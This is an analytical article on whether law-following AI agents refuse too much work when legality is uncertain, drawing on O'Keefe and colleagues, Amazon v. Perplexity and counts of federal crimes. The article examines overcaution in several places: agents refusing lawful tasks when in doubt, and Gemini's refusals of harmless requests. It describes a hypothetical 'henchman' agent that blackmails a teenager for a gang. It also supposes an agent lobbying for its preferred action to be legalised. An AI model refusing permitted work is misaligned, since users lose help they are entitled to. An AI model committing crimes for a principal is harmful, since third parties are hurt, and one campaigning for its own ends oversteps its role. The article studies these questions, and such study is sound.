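# Over-refusal by AI agents when legality is uncertain

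## What law-following AI is and why it might refuse too much

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Law-following AI is the proposal that such an agent should refuse to break the law, even when the people it works for tell it to. The proposal has an obvious appeal, but much useful activity is of doubtful legality, and an agent that refuses whenever it is in doubt will refuse a good deal of work it should have done. Supporters of the proposal concede that it has some such drawback. How large the drawback is, and how much of it a better design could avoid, are still open questions.

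Legal scholars who considered law-following AI in earlier decades tended to assume that a computer could obey only laws that somebody had first translated into code, which is hard to do with a word like "reasonable". Large language models, the text-trained systems on which today's agents run, can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, and this has revived the idea. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, sets out its present form, arguing that an agent should serve people loyally within the limits of the law.

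### Why loyalty is not enough

The article borrows a framework from law and economics in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, a person or organisation such as a shopper, a firm or a ministry. It focuses on very capable agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though it acknowledges that a statute would need a less demanding definition. The looser definition is more useful for studying refusal, since a simple booking assistant can also turn down requests.

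Most research on making AI systems behave as people want aims first at intent alignment, which means that an agent reliably tries to do what its principal intends. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Even if somebody did, the agent would obey the law for an honest principal who wanted it to, but would effectively help a criminal principal break it.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that breaks the law for its principal when doing so benefits the principal on balance. It obeys the law when that helps keep its principal out of trouble, much as a smuggler with drugs in the car keeps to the speed limit. It has no fear of prison and no reason to testify against its principal. In one of their scenarios, an agent joins an online group of cryptocurrency enthusiasts under a false name. A sixteen-year-old in the group posts a screenshot showing that he has turned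 $1,000 into more than $100,000. The agent identifies him using data bought from brokers, fabricates compromising images of him, threatens to send them to hundreds of his contacts, and collects $90,000 for the gang that runs it. This is not a failure of intent alignment, because the agent did what its principals wanted.

So some constraint must come from outside the principal's wishes. One candidate is value alignment, in which the developer builds in ethical limits of its own choosing. The argument for using law instead, or at least alongside it, is mainly that law is more legitimate. Elected legislatures make statutes, the sources of law are few and public, and courts settle disputes about what the words mean, which no institution does for ethics.

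### Two duties and a limited scope

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define a law-following agent as one that refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If a company director tells an agent to hide income from the tax office, the order is unlawful and the agent should decline it. If the director asks what a competitor charges, the order is lawful, but the agent could carry it out by reading published price lists or by logging in with a stolen password. The agent should find the prices without using the password.

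The duty to refuse unlawful orders puts the agent in conflict with its principal, but the duty to avoid unlawful means usually matches what the principal wants. According to the 2025 article, most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed others to benefit them. An agent can be too cautious under either duty, with much the same result for the user. It may mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, or it may accept the order and then abandon the task because it wrongly believes the task can't be done lawfully.

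O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, agents should comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. This is narrower than the article's title suggests, since they do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think it much more important that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, they leave open which laws belong in the set, and they accept that an agent should perhaps sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. They are unsure whether the law should require such compliance outside government and a few comparable domains.

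O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are blunter about the limits in a shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They insist on law-following agents where the state uses its most coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and imprisonment. They profess no strong opinion on how to regulate private users' agents, and they think that following literally every law would probably be "over-burdensome and impracticable". They would exempt some agents even within government, such as those that design leaflets for national parks.

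Government agents get special emphasis because officials and states enjoy immunities that make lawsuits a weak deterrent, whereas the victim of a private person's agent can often sue. In practice, governments are restrained partly because the humans who staff them may refuse to go along. The 2025 article describes an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent did the same thing in the warden's place, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, on the article's reading of current federal and state law. Having an agent that would refuse to forge the note is therefore worth some inconvenience.

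On its own, this proposal would give a shopper or a freelance programmer little to fear, but the broader research programme goes further. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how law can guide the design of AI systems in general. It describes law as a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour, to which other safeguards can be added. For example, a legally aligned system would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product and would respect copyright when building a website. Few people would object to either aim, but enthusiasm can be hard to distinguish from misrepresentation, and borrowing from infringement, and agents that do commercial work would face both problems daily. The objection that following the law makes agents too cautious is therefore far stronger against a legal minimum for every agent than against the article's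 own claim about police, prisons and prosecutors.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal

An agent over-refuses when it declines a request it should have carried out, and under-refuses when it carries out a request it should have declined. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) uses a familiar example of over-refusal from OpenAI, in which a small shopkeeper asks which methods of shoplifting to look out for. Declining because the request contains the word "shoplifting" protects nobody. An agent would under-refuse if a tenant asked it for three months of false payslips to give a prospective landlord and it produced them.

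The shopkeeper's request was harmless, and the usual tests of over-refusal cover only harmless requests. Pattison and colleagues add a harder class of request, in which the user does want to break a rule but the rule does not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a regulation from a body with no jurisdiction. They use the term "blind refusal" for refusing without considering whether the rule deserves obedience. The designers of a law-following agent may want it to refuse to help someone break a valid but bad law, and whether that counts as over-refusal depends on whether the standard is law or morality. But many of the rules that Pattison and colleagues examine come from landlords, clubs and employers, and breaking a club's rule is seldom against the law. An agent that refuses because it treats every such rule as a statute should count as refusing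 too much under either standard.

Arguments for constraining AI by law rather than by its developers' ethics rest partly on a case of over-refusal. In early 2024, Google's Gemini declined to make pictures of a white couple while making them of couples of other races. Google later explained that the model had become far more cautious than intended and had mistaken some harmless requests for sensitive ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the episode to show why constraints chosen by a company provoke resentment. Law may well be a more legitimate source of constraints, but that would not stop an overcautious system from misreading requests. A system trained to avoid illegality could refuse harmless requests, just as one trained to avoid offence did.

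Over-refusal can also be dangerous. The workshop report considers autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict. A weapon with permissive rules for choosing targets will harm civilians, but one that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target may endanger the soldiers who depend on it. Most refusals do far less harm. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues expect, in the same report, that how developers handle this balance for illegal requests may determine whether people accept law-following AI as a reasonable constraint.

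In 2022, in the informal posts that grew into the 2025 article, O'Keefe considered an agent built simply to minimise legal noncompliance, and rejected it because it would be risk-averse "to the point of being useless". Such an agent would estimate the probability that each available action breaks some law, and choose the action with the lowest probability. Sending an invoice carries a small risk, perhaps one in ten thousand, of breaking a rule on tax or consumer credit. Doing nothing usually carries less. Because the agent gives no weight to the benefit of the task, it would never send the invoice, and would avoid most other work for the same reason. O'Keefe proposed instead that an agent keep legal risk to an acceptable level.

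### The objection step by step

An agent need not be as extreme as that to be a nuisance. The general objection to law-following AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much valuable activity is technically unlawful or legally doubtful.
2. A law-following agent will refuse when it is in doubt.
3. These refusals destroy much value.
4. Users can and will move to unconstrained systems, meaning AI systems that do not refuse on grounds of legality.
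5. So the constraint costs much and prevents little.

Proponents have granted parts of this. The 2025 article calls every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals" and expects a healthy demand for henchmen if the market offers them. It supposes that many ordinary people would not mind an agent that cut a few legal corners for them. It also accepts that law-following AI would be much less attractive if the loss of efficiency were large and unavoidable. The dispute is therefore largely about how large these effects are and how far designers can change them.

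How much valuable activity is unlawful or legally doubtful is an empirical question, answered by examining statutes and what people do. Designers affect the answer only by choosing which laws the agent must follow. Whether an agent refuses when it is in doubt, however, depends mostly on its design. The definition of a law-following agent doesn't specify how sure the agent must be before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should ever take an action that it predicts may be unlawful, and answer that the rule is "probably not 'never'". Experiments are needed to find out what existing systems do when they are in doubt.

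The loss from a refusal depends partly on how much of the task the agent abandons. If it stops at the first legal question, the whole task is lost; if it does the uncontroversial nine-tenths and asks about the rest, very little is lost. However, the 2025 article warns that an agent would be dramatically less efficient if it had to consult a human lawyer over every legal question, and proposes relying on AI systems that can give sound legal advice quickly. Any estimate of the loss must also subtract the harm that the refused tasks would have done. Refusing to help with a fraud, for example, is a loss to the fraudster but should not count as value destroyed.

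Whether users will leave is again an empirical question, but government policy can change the answer. O'Keefe and colleagues predict that some people will choose henchmen as long as they are available and no significant legal mechanism discourages their use. For government, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund AI agents only if they are proven to follow the law. A department under that condition would have no rival supplier to turn to, but the objection survives in another form, because requiring proof before deployment could slow the state's adoption of AI and so weaken its capacity to act. The 2025 article calls this perhaps the most significant objection to its proposal for government.

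The objection concludes that refusals harm society while preventing little lawbreaking, but these two claims are in tension. If users can easily switch to another company's agent, they get their work done elsewhere, and society loses little from the refusals, even if the cautious company loses revenue. If they can't switch, the refusals may do substantial harm, but the constraint also prevents a good deal of lawbreaking. For both claims to hold, careful users with innocent but legally doubtful tasks must stay and put up with the refusals while determined lawbreakers leave. That is quite plausible, since the least scrupulous users have the most to gain by leaving, but establishing it would take evidence about which users switch, not just how many.

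It also applies almost entirely to unlawful orders. A user who wants help with a fraud has a reason to look for an unconstrained system, but one who wants a competitor's price list has no reason to look for an agent that will steal a password to get it. That user has some reason to avoid such an agent, since the user may be held responsible for the theft. Even if every would-be criminal switched to other systems, the duty to avoid unlawful means would still protect third parties from the remaining users' agents.

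## What it means for legality to be uncertain

The objection to law-following AI assumes that an agent refuses when it is in doubt, but an agent can be in doubt about the law for several different reasons. It may not have found the rule. The rule may be too vague for anyone to apply with confidence before a court does. The rule may be clear, but the agent may lack a fact about the case. Or the act may be so new that nobody who made the rules considered it. Some of these doubts take a minute to clear up and others take years, so the cost of stopping depends heavily on which of them the agent faces. (A clear rule that the authorities seldom enforce is a separate problem, and so is doubt about which country's law applies.)

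### Four reasons for doubt

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to order a two-metre fence and book someone to install it. Whether she needs permission depends on a local planning rule, which may have an exception for corner plots. The agent can find out by reading the council's published rule or asking its planning office. In his 2022 posts, O'Keefe proposed that an agent should recognise when it is too unsure about the law and consult a human or automated legal expert, which he called the "Counselor". Such a consultation should nearly always settle the question for a fence, so an agent that refused to order one would simply have failed to do its research.

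Research helps less when the rule is a loose standard that courts apply after someone has acted. Suppose a trade association asks an agent to reprint four paragraphs of a rival's report in its newsletter, with comments. American copyright law permits "fair use", and judges decide what is fair by weighing several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A good lawyer could estimate the association's chances, but only a court can settle the question, and only if the rival sues. O'Keefe thought that waiting for a judgment would cost too much in cases like this, and that an agent should act on its best estimate of what a fair court would decide.

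Sometimes the law is clear but the agent lacks a fact, which somebody else usually knows. Suppose a dentist asks an agent to text an offer on teeth whitening to 2,000 former patients, in a place where the law requires each patient's consent. If the patients consented, the agent can send the messages. The dentist's records will show whether they did, and asking the dentist may be enough. But the person who knows the fact often benefits if the agent believes one answer rather than another. An agent can check some facts independently, such as whether a builder holds a licence, if the licensing body keeps a public register. It can't check a person's intentions this way. A man who asks for his former wife's new address may want to serve her with court papers or to frighten her, and only he knows which.

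As an example of new conduct, suppose a member of a housing association will be abroad during its annual meeting and asks an agent to attend online and vote as it thinks best. The statute lets her appoint "a person" as her proxy. Its drafters chose that word when only people could follow a debate, so it is little evidence of whether they would have accepted software. A court could read the word broadly or narrowly. The legislature could give a better answer by deciding whether it wants software to vote at meetings, but it may not consider the question for years. A judge in the newsletter case would at least have many earlier fair-use decisions to reason from.

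### Shopping where the owner forbids it

A single errand can raise several of these doubts. Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to her Amazon account and buy a water filter for under $40. She has given the agent permission to use her account, but Amazon objects to the agent shopping there. In September 2026, Amazon began showing a notice to people who sent Meta's assistant, Muse, to shop on its site. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the notice read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use."

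The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which Congress passed against hacking. It makes it a crime to obtain information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The Congressional Research Service explains that a protected computer means any computer connected to the internet. Victims who suffer certain kinds of damage can also sue. Since almost everything an online agent does involves someone else's computer, the legality of its actions often depends on what counts as authorisation.

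In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched for a licence plate in a database that his department let him use only for law enforcement. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted ones for a bad reason. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr describes this as a test of whether a gate is up or down, in which a person breaks the law only by getting past a gate that is down. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can be a gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password. This matters for agents because most website owners who forbid them do so first in writing.

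The following year, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered web pages that anyone can read. hiQ, a data company, had used a bot to copy public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court reasoned that a public page has no gate. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* notes that the court found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether its conduct was lawful, which was enough for a temporary order but not a final ruling. Lawyers often cite the case more broadly, as holding that copying public data is never unauthorised access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's briefing, does so. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. An agent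 that had relied on the appeal ruling would probably have been right about the hacking statute but wrong about the contract.

Amazon accounts require passwords, so the water filter example needs a different precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues after a cease-and-desist letter, it violates the CFAA. The ruling seems bad for shopping agents, and Amazon relied on it.

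### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser sends all the requests to Amazon. Perplexity declined to give those requests a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

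Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent, alleging that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon had already contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep out of those accounts while the case continued. Following *Power Ventures*, she found that the customers' permission did not count as Amazon's. Law360 reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had put her order on hold, and the court set the order aside on 4 August.

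The court's main reason was the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon through it. Perplexity had not, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, since Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser. They considered the effects of a ban as well. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

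McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but points out that it decides little. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways and added in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms with its own users. A court might well rule differently on an assistant whose servers contacted Amazon directly.

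Thirteen months after Amazon sued Perplexity, the two companies were still arguing over which claims a court should hear. In September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

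While the law is unsettled, an agent asked to buy the water filter could be too permissive or too cautious. A permissive agent would log in with the saved password, present itself as an ordinary browser, and buy the filter. If it worked as Comet does, its developer would have a good defence under the CFAA, but its user might be breaking her contract with Amazon without knowing it. A cautious agent would read Amazon's terms and refuse the whole task. That would keep her out of legal trouble but also deny her help that carries much less risk, such as comparing filters on pages that anyone can read.

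A more sensible agent would compare the filters, tell her that Amazon forbids agents to use her account, and leave her to log in and pay, which would take her a minute or two. But one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that it doesn't identify itself while browsing. If the sensible agent does identify itself, Amazon can block it, while a rival that doesn't may get through.

The right answer also depends on which laws the agent has to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to rigorously obey mainly a core of laws that includes constitutional and criminal law. Under the August ruling, an agent built like Comet could probably buy the filter without violating that core, because breaking a shop's terms is ordinarily a matter of contract law. It could not buy the filter if it also had to honour every contract its user had signed.

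### Who answers for what an agent does

Amazon and Perplexity disagree about what an agent is. Amazon told reporters that shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared them to food-delivery services, which deal with restaurants as separate businesses. Perplexity regards its assistant as something the customer has chosen to use, like a browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI supported Perplexity on appeal by joining the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

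Both companies have money at stake. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants. Perplexity says Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. So each company's account of the law shows how it would like the courts to rule, but doesn't help much in predicting their decisions.

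The law firm Ropes & Gray tells developers that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are safer under the CFAA, but that the August ruling does not give them general permission to bypass a website's restrictions. It tells website owners to write explicit terms about AI and to enforce them with technical measures such as bot detection. If owners take this advice, agents will encounter many more websites whose terms forbid them, and an agent that obeys all such terms will refuse more often, even if no legislature changes the law. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries in comments on McCarthy's post that people could accidentally incur serious liability unless they check that they have permission for each service they visit. But he also sees why the law might support an owner who has clearly refused permission.

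*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader complaint about existing technical standards. They can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access to a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether its authority was valid. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes a registry that would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. It also warns about strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, even without fault. If lawmakers impose it before businesses can manage and insure the risk, many businesses may be unable to use agents at all.

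Courts do find someone to hold responsible, so "gap" is perhaps too strong a word. In one case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In another, a Californian case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, the court let a claimant argue that the vendor had acted as the employer's agent. Under these decisions and the Ninth Circuit's ruling about Comet's users, responsibility may fall on the business that deploys the software, the company that sells it, or the person who gives it instructions. Businesses have no way to know in advance which it will be.

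Who bears the legal risk affects how often agents refuse. A user who bears the risk of a doubtful purchase can weigh it against how much she wants a water filter. A developer that bears the risk gains little from any one purchase and may have to pay for every one that goes wrong, so it has good reason to train its agent to decline. California gave developers another reason in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The more such suits succeed, the more developers will do to avoid being sued, including making their agents refuse more errands.

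### Conduct that no lawmaker considered

A commenter discussing O'Keefe's 2022 posts raised the example of mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. No legislature has made rules for it, so a law-following agent would have to decide how existing law applies. It might decide that uploading is murder and refuse. It might decide that uploading is a medical procedure and spend years at medical school, even though it had worked out the technique in five minutes. It might find no law on the subject and upload anyone it chose. Or it might classify itself as medical equipment and look for a doctor it could persuade to operate it.

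The commenter objected that old laws give arbitrary answers to new questions, because the outcome depends on how the laws happened to be worded. It would be better for people to think seriously about uploading and decide, or for the agent to act on its view of what is good for them.

The Comet ruling gives this charge some support. The judges cited a dictionary for the meaning of "whoever", and much of the case depended on that word. However, they also asked what Congress had meant the statute to prevent and how each reading would affect ordinary users. Judges have long had ways to avoid the silly results that can come from reading an old law literally. O'Keefe proposed that agents use the same methods of interpretation, so the commenter's pedantic agent would be a poor example of his proposal.

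He first replied that he wanted agents to follow a defined set of laws, not all of them. He then argued that a law-following agent would make it more likely that people decided the question. In what he called a cartoon version, the agent would say that it was unclear whether uploading was legal, that uploading would be very bad if illegal because it might be murder, and that it couldn't proceed until somebody clarified the matter. People could change the existing rule if they disliked it. An agent that knew nothing about the law would not have this reason to stop.

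O'Keefe also argued that law is better written down and more widely agreed than an idealised account of what humanity would want, and that it has its own ways of resolving ambiguities. The commenter replied that if people have a good process for settling disputes, the agent could be told to avoid doing bad things and leave the rest to that process. One answer is that the word "bad" gives an arbitrator much less to work with than a statute does. The commenter's other point is harder to answer. Suppose a patient who has never heard of uploading asks the agent to cure his cancer. The agent might not mention uploading, even if it were a very good idea, because it was illegal on a technicality. Or it might try to persuade people to legalise whatever it wanted to do. An agent that stops to ask still chooses what to ask and how to ask it. It could mention uploading and its legal doubts without campaigning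 for legalisation, but that takes restraint as well as respect for the law.

O'Keefe's advice to act on a best estimate is compatible with his advice to stop for clarification once we consider the stakes. The agent in his example stops partly because uploading might be murder. If the water filter turns out to be a mistake, the user has broken a shop's terms and may lose her account.

It also matters whether anyone can answer in time. The planning office can tell the homeowner about her fence this week, and the dentist can check his records this afternoon, so an agent can reasonably stop and ask them. The shopper can't get a ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* by asking, and if her agent had waited for certainty since Amazon sued, she would have gone more than a year without a filter. Uploading a healthy person can wait for the legislature, even if that takes a decade, because the harm of a mistake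 could be enormous and permanent. The patient with cancer can't wait that long, and for him a delay may be as final as a mistake. O'Keefe's cartoon agent, which waits for clarification, might let him die before lawyers decided how to classify the procedure.

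## Laws that few people fully obey

Some laws are clear, yet hardly anyone fully obeys them. A motorist driving 68 miles an hour in a 65 zone is clearly breaking the law, but she doesn't expect trouble because most police officers overlook a few miles an hour. An agent in her place would know what the law says, but it would still have to decide whether to obey the limit as written or as people treat it. If ordinary life is full of rules like this, an agent that obeys them all will refuse a lot of work that nobody minds people doing, however well it understands the law.

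Many American lawyers believe that ordinary life is indeed full of them. Their argument usually starts from the number of federal crimes.

### Counting federal crimes

Nobody knows how many federal crimes there are. Congress keeps no list, and it has scattered crimes among statutes on farming, shipping, banking and many other subjects. A report for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, explains that counting them is hard even for someone who reads every statute, because federal law has no general definition of a crime and a section that forbids several acts may create one crime or several. The Mercatus Center's *Quantifying Overcriminalization in Federal Law* gives the example of a paragraph that lists eight crimes and then states the punishment once.

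In the 1980s, Justice Department officials went through 23,000 pages of statutes by hand and counted about 3,000 crimes. By 1998 the American Bar Association considered that figure out of date but lacked the resources to repeat the count. Instead, it searched a database for words such as "fine" and "imprison" and reported 1,020 sections and subsections that created crimes. John Baker, a law professor, added the new crimes that Congress created and estimated that there were at least 4,450 by 2007.

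*Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic count of crimes in the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. It was a joint project of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. The team wrote a program to search the whole Code for the language that legislators use to create crimes. Searching for single words produced too many false matches. Only 28 of 100 sections containing some form of "fine" created a crime, and the word also appears in a provision on gifts of fine art to the Capitol. The team settled on twelve longer phrases, such as "imprisoned not more than". They then read 100 sections that contained at least one of these phrases and found that 98 created a crime. They also read 100 sections without any of the phrases, and none created a crime.

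By this method, 1,510 of the Code's 48,367 sections in 2019 created at least one crime. The team read samples of those sections and found an average of about three crimes per section in the main criminal title and about four per section elsewhere. From these averages, the team estimated a total of 5,199 crimes.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Finding no crimes in 100 sections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 1,400 more among the remaining 47,000 or so sections, nearly as many as the program found. Canaparo and colleagues accept that their phrases may have missed some. The number of sections that create crimes rose by 36% between 1994 and 2019, but more than half of the increase came in the first two years. They estimate about 25 new sections a year since 2007 by comparing their total with Baker's for that year, but the two counts used different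 methods. Their own program finds 1,413 sections in 2007, which implies about eight new ones a year between then and 2019.

None of these counts includes crimes that agencies create by regulation, and federal regulations fill more than 175,000 pages. Writers often put the number of regulatory crimes at 300,000. That figure dates back to at least 1991, when the law professor John Coffee cited it as someone else's estimate.

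President Trump's executive order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, acknowledges that probably nobody knows how many regulatory offences there are, including the Justice Department staff who enforce them. It gave agencies a year to list every regulatory offence they can enforce, with its penalties and the state of mind it requires. It also discourages the prosecution of people who had no reason to know that they were breaking a rule. But it repeals no offence, so an AI agent that refuses to break an obscure regulation it has read would still refuse.

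### Many crimes, but how many breaches?

The best-known figure for everyday lawbreaking comes from the title of Harvey Silverglate's *Three Felonies a Day* (2009). Silverglate, a Boston defence lawyer, claimed that a typical professional probably commits several federal crimes a day without knowing it. He did not base the number three on a count. The book is a collection of prosecutions that he considered abusive, and it is better evidence of how far prosecutors can stretch a vague statute than of how often most people break the law.

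One of the defendants, Bradford Councilman, helped run a company that gave email accounts to book dealers. Prosecutors charged him under the wiretap laws in 2001 because the company had copied messages on their way to the dealers, and a jury acquitted him about six years later. Silverglate says the statute was out of date with how email works. But according to the indictment, Councilman had the company specifically copy messages from Amazon to gain an advantage over a competitor. Most professionals don't do that in a normal day's work, so his case is weak evidence that they commit three felonies a day.

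In 2007, the law professor Tim Wu described a game that federal prosecutors in Manhattan used to play over beer. Somebody would name a celebrity, such as Mother Teresa or John Lennon, and the junior prosecutors had to think of a crime for which they could plausibly indict that person. They favoured broad and obscure offences like making false statements or obstructing the mail. The game depends on broad statutes, but also on the players' freedom to imagine the facts.

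Neil Gorsuch, a Supreme Court justice, and his former clerk Janie Nitze make the fullest recent case in *Over Ruled* (2024), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite on the burden of obeying every law. Gorsuch and Nitze write that all federal statutes fitted into a single volume less than a century ago and filled 54 volumes by 2018. Like Silverglate, they argue mostly from cases. In one, prosecutors accused John Yates, a fisherman, of having undersized grouper thrown overboard after an inspector had measured them. They charged him under a law against destroying evidence, which Congress had passed after the Enron accounting scandal, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2015. In another, Marty Hahne, a children's magician in Missouri, needed a federal licence for his rabbit and then a written plan for looking after it in a disaster.

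The prosecution of Yates may well have been excessive, but the rule on the size of grouper was clear and protected the fish stock. A law-following agent on his boat would have measured the catch and put the undersized fish back, and no one would have lost much. The magician's case supports the objection better. An agent that handled his bookings and took every regulation seriously might have cancelled a birthday party because he had no evacuation plan for his rabbit.

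Some scholars think the complaint is overblown. Klein and Grobey (2012), in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, argue that unfair prosecutions have put few if any unwitting people in prison, because the Supreme Court has repaired badly drafted statutes by requiring proof of a guilty state of mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), for instance, a man was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could. Federal prosecutors also bring fewer than one in twenty of the country's felony prosecutions.

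This is a good reply to the claim that honest people are in danger of prison, but a weaker one to the objection against law-following AI, which requires only that people often break rules, whether or not anyone prosecutes them. A guilty state of mind matters here too, because an agent that has looked everything up can seldom plead ignorance. In American tax law, a person who sincerely misunderstands a duty to pay has not wilfully evaded it, but an agent that knows the duty and ignores it cannot offer that excuse on its principal's behalf.

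*Infringement Nation* (2007), by the copyright scholar John Tehranian, counts the copyright infringements in an imaginary law professor's day. The professor quotes other people's emails in his replies, hands out articles, reads a poem to his class and sings at a birthday dinner. The total is 83 acts of infringement, with a maximum liability of $12.45 million. Courts would probably excuse some of them as fair use, and nobody expects a lawsuit over a quoted email. Still, an AI agent that answers email would face the problem of quoting other people's messages dozens of times in a morning.

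The number of crimes on the books is a poor measure of how often people break the law. Better evidence comes from particular activities, such as driving and copying, where technical breaches seem to be routine. Most of these breaches are minor offences or civil wrongs, far less serious than the felonies in Silverglate's title. An agent that obeyed every rule would therefore meet the problem constantly, but would avoid most of it if it obeyed only serious criminal law.

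### Why rules are broader than their enforcement

O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 1985 article in which the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt explained why legislators write rules like these. Broad rules are easy to draft and administer, so officials adopt them even when neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to apply them in full. The authorities would like people to drive at a speed that suits the road, the weather and the traffic, but if a statute said only that, drivers and officers would often disagree about what it required. A numerical limit is easier to post, and violations are easier to prove. It also forbids some safe driving on clear, empty roads, and officers correct for that by not enforcing the limit in those cases.

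Police are lenient about speeding even when a machine measures the speed. Local police near Prague set their speed cameras to ignore anyone less than 14 kilometres an hour over the limit. American officers often write down a lower speed than they measured, so that the driver pays a smaller fine. Legislators who expect this leniency have reason to set a lower limit. An agent that treated that limit as the true maximum would then follow a stricter rule than anyone intended.

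In copyright, the leniency comes from private owners. Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008) defines tolerated use as infringement that a copyright owner may know about but does nothing to stop. Fans who fill a website with stills and plot summaries from a television series may be infringing, but the studio may tolerate it because it likes the publicity, wants to keep the fans' goodwill, or thinks a lawsuit isn't worth the money. If a fan asks an agent to add twenty stills to the site and the agent asks the studio's lawyers for permission, the lawyers may well refuse, since a written licence gives the studio nothing and sets an awkward precedent. Asking the person who knows the answer works for a dentist's records, but here it could end the tolerance that the fans rely on.

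Predicting what a court would decide doesn't help much either. A court might well hold that the stills infringe copyright, but the case will never reach one. To behave as a sensible fan would, the agent must predict what the copyright owner will tolerate, which has little to do with the law.

### The case against perfect enforcement

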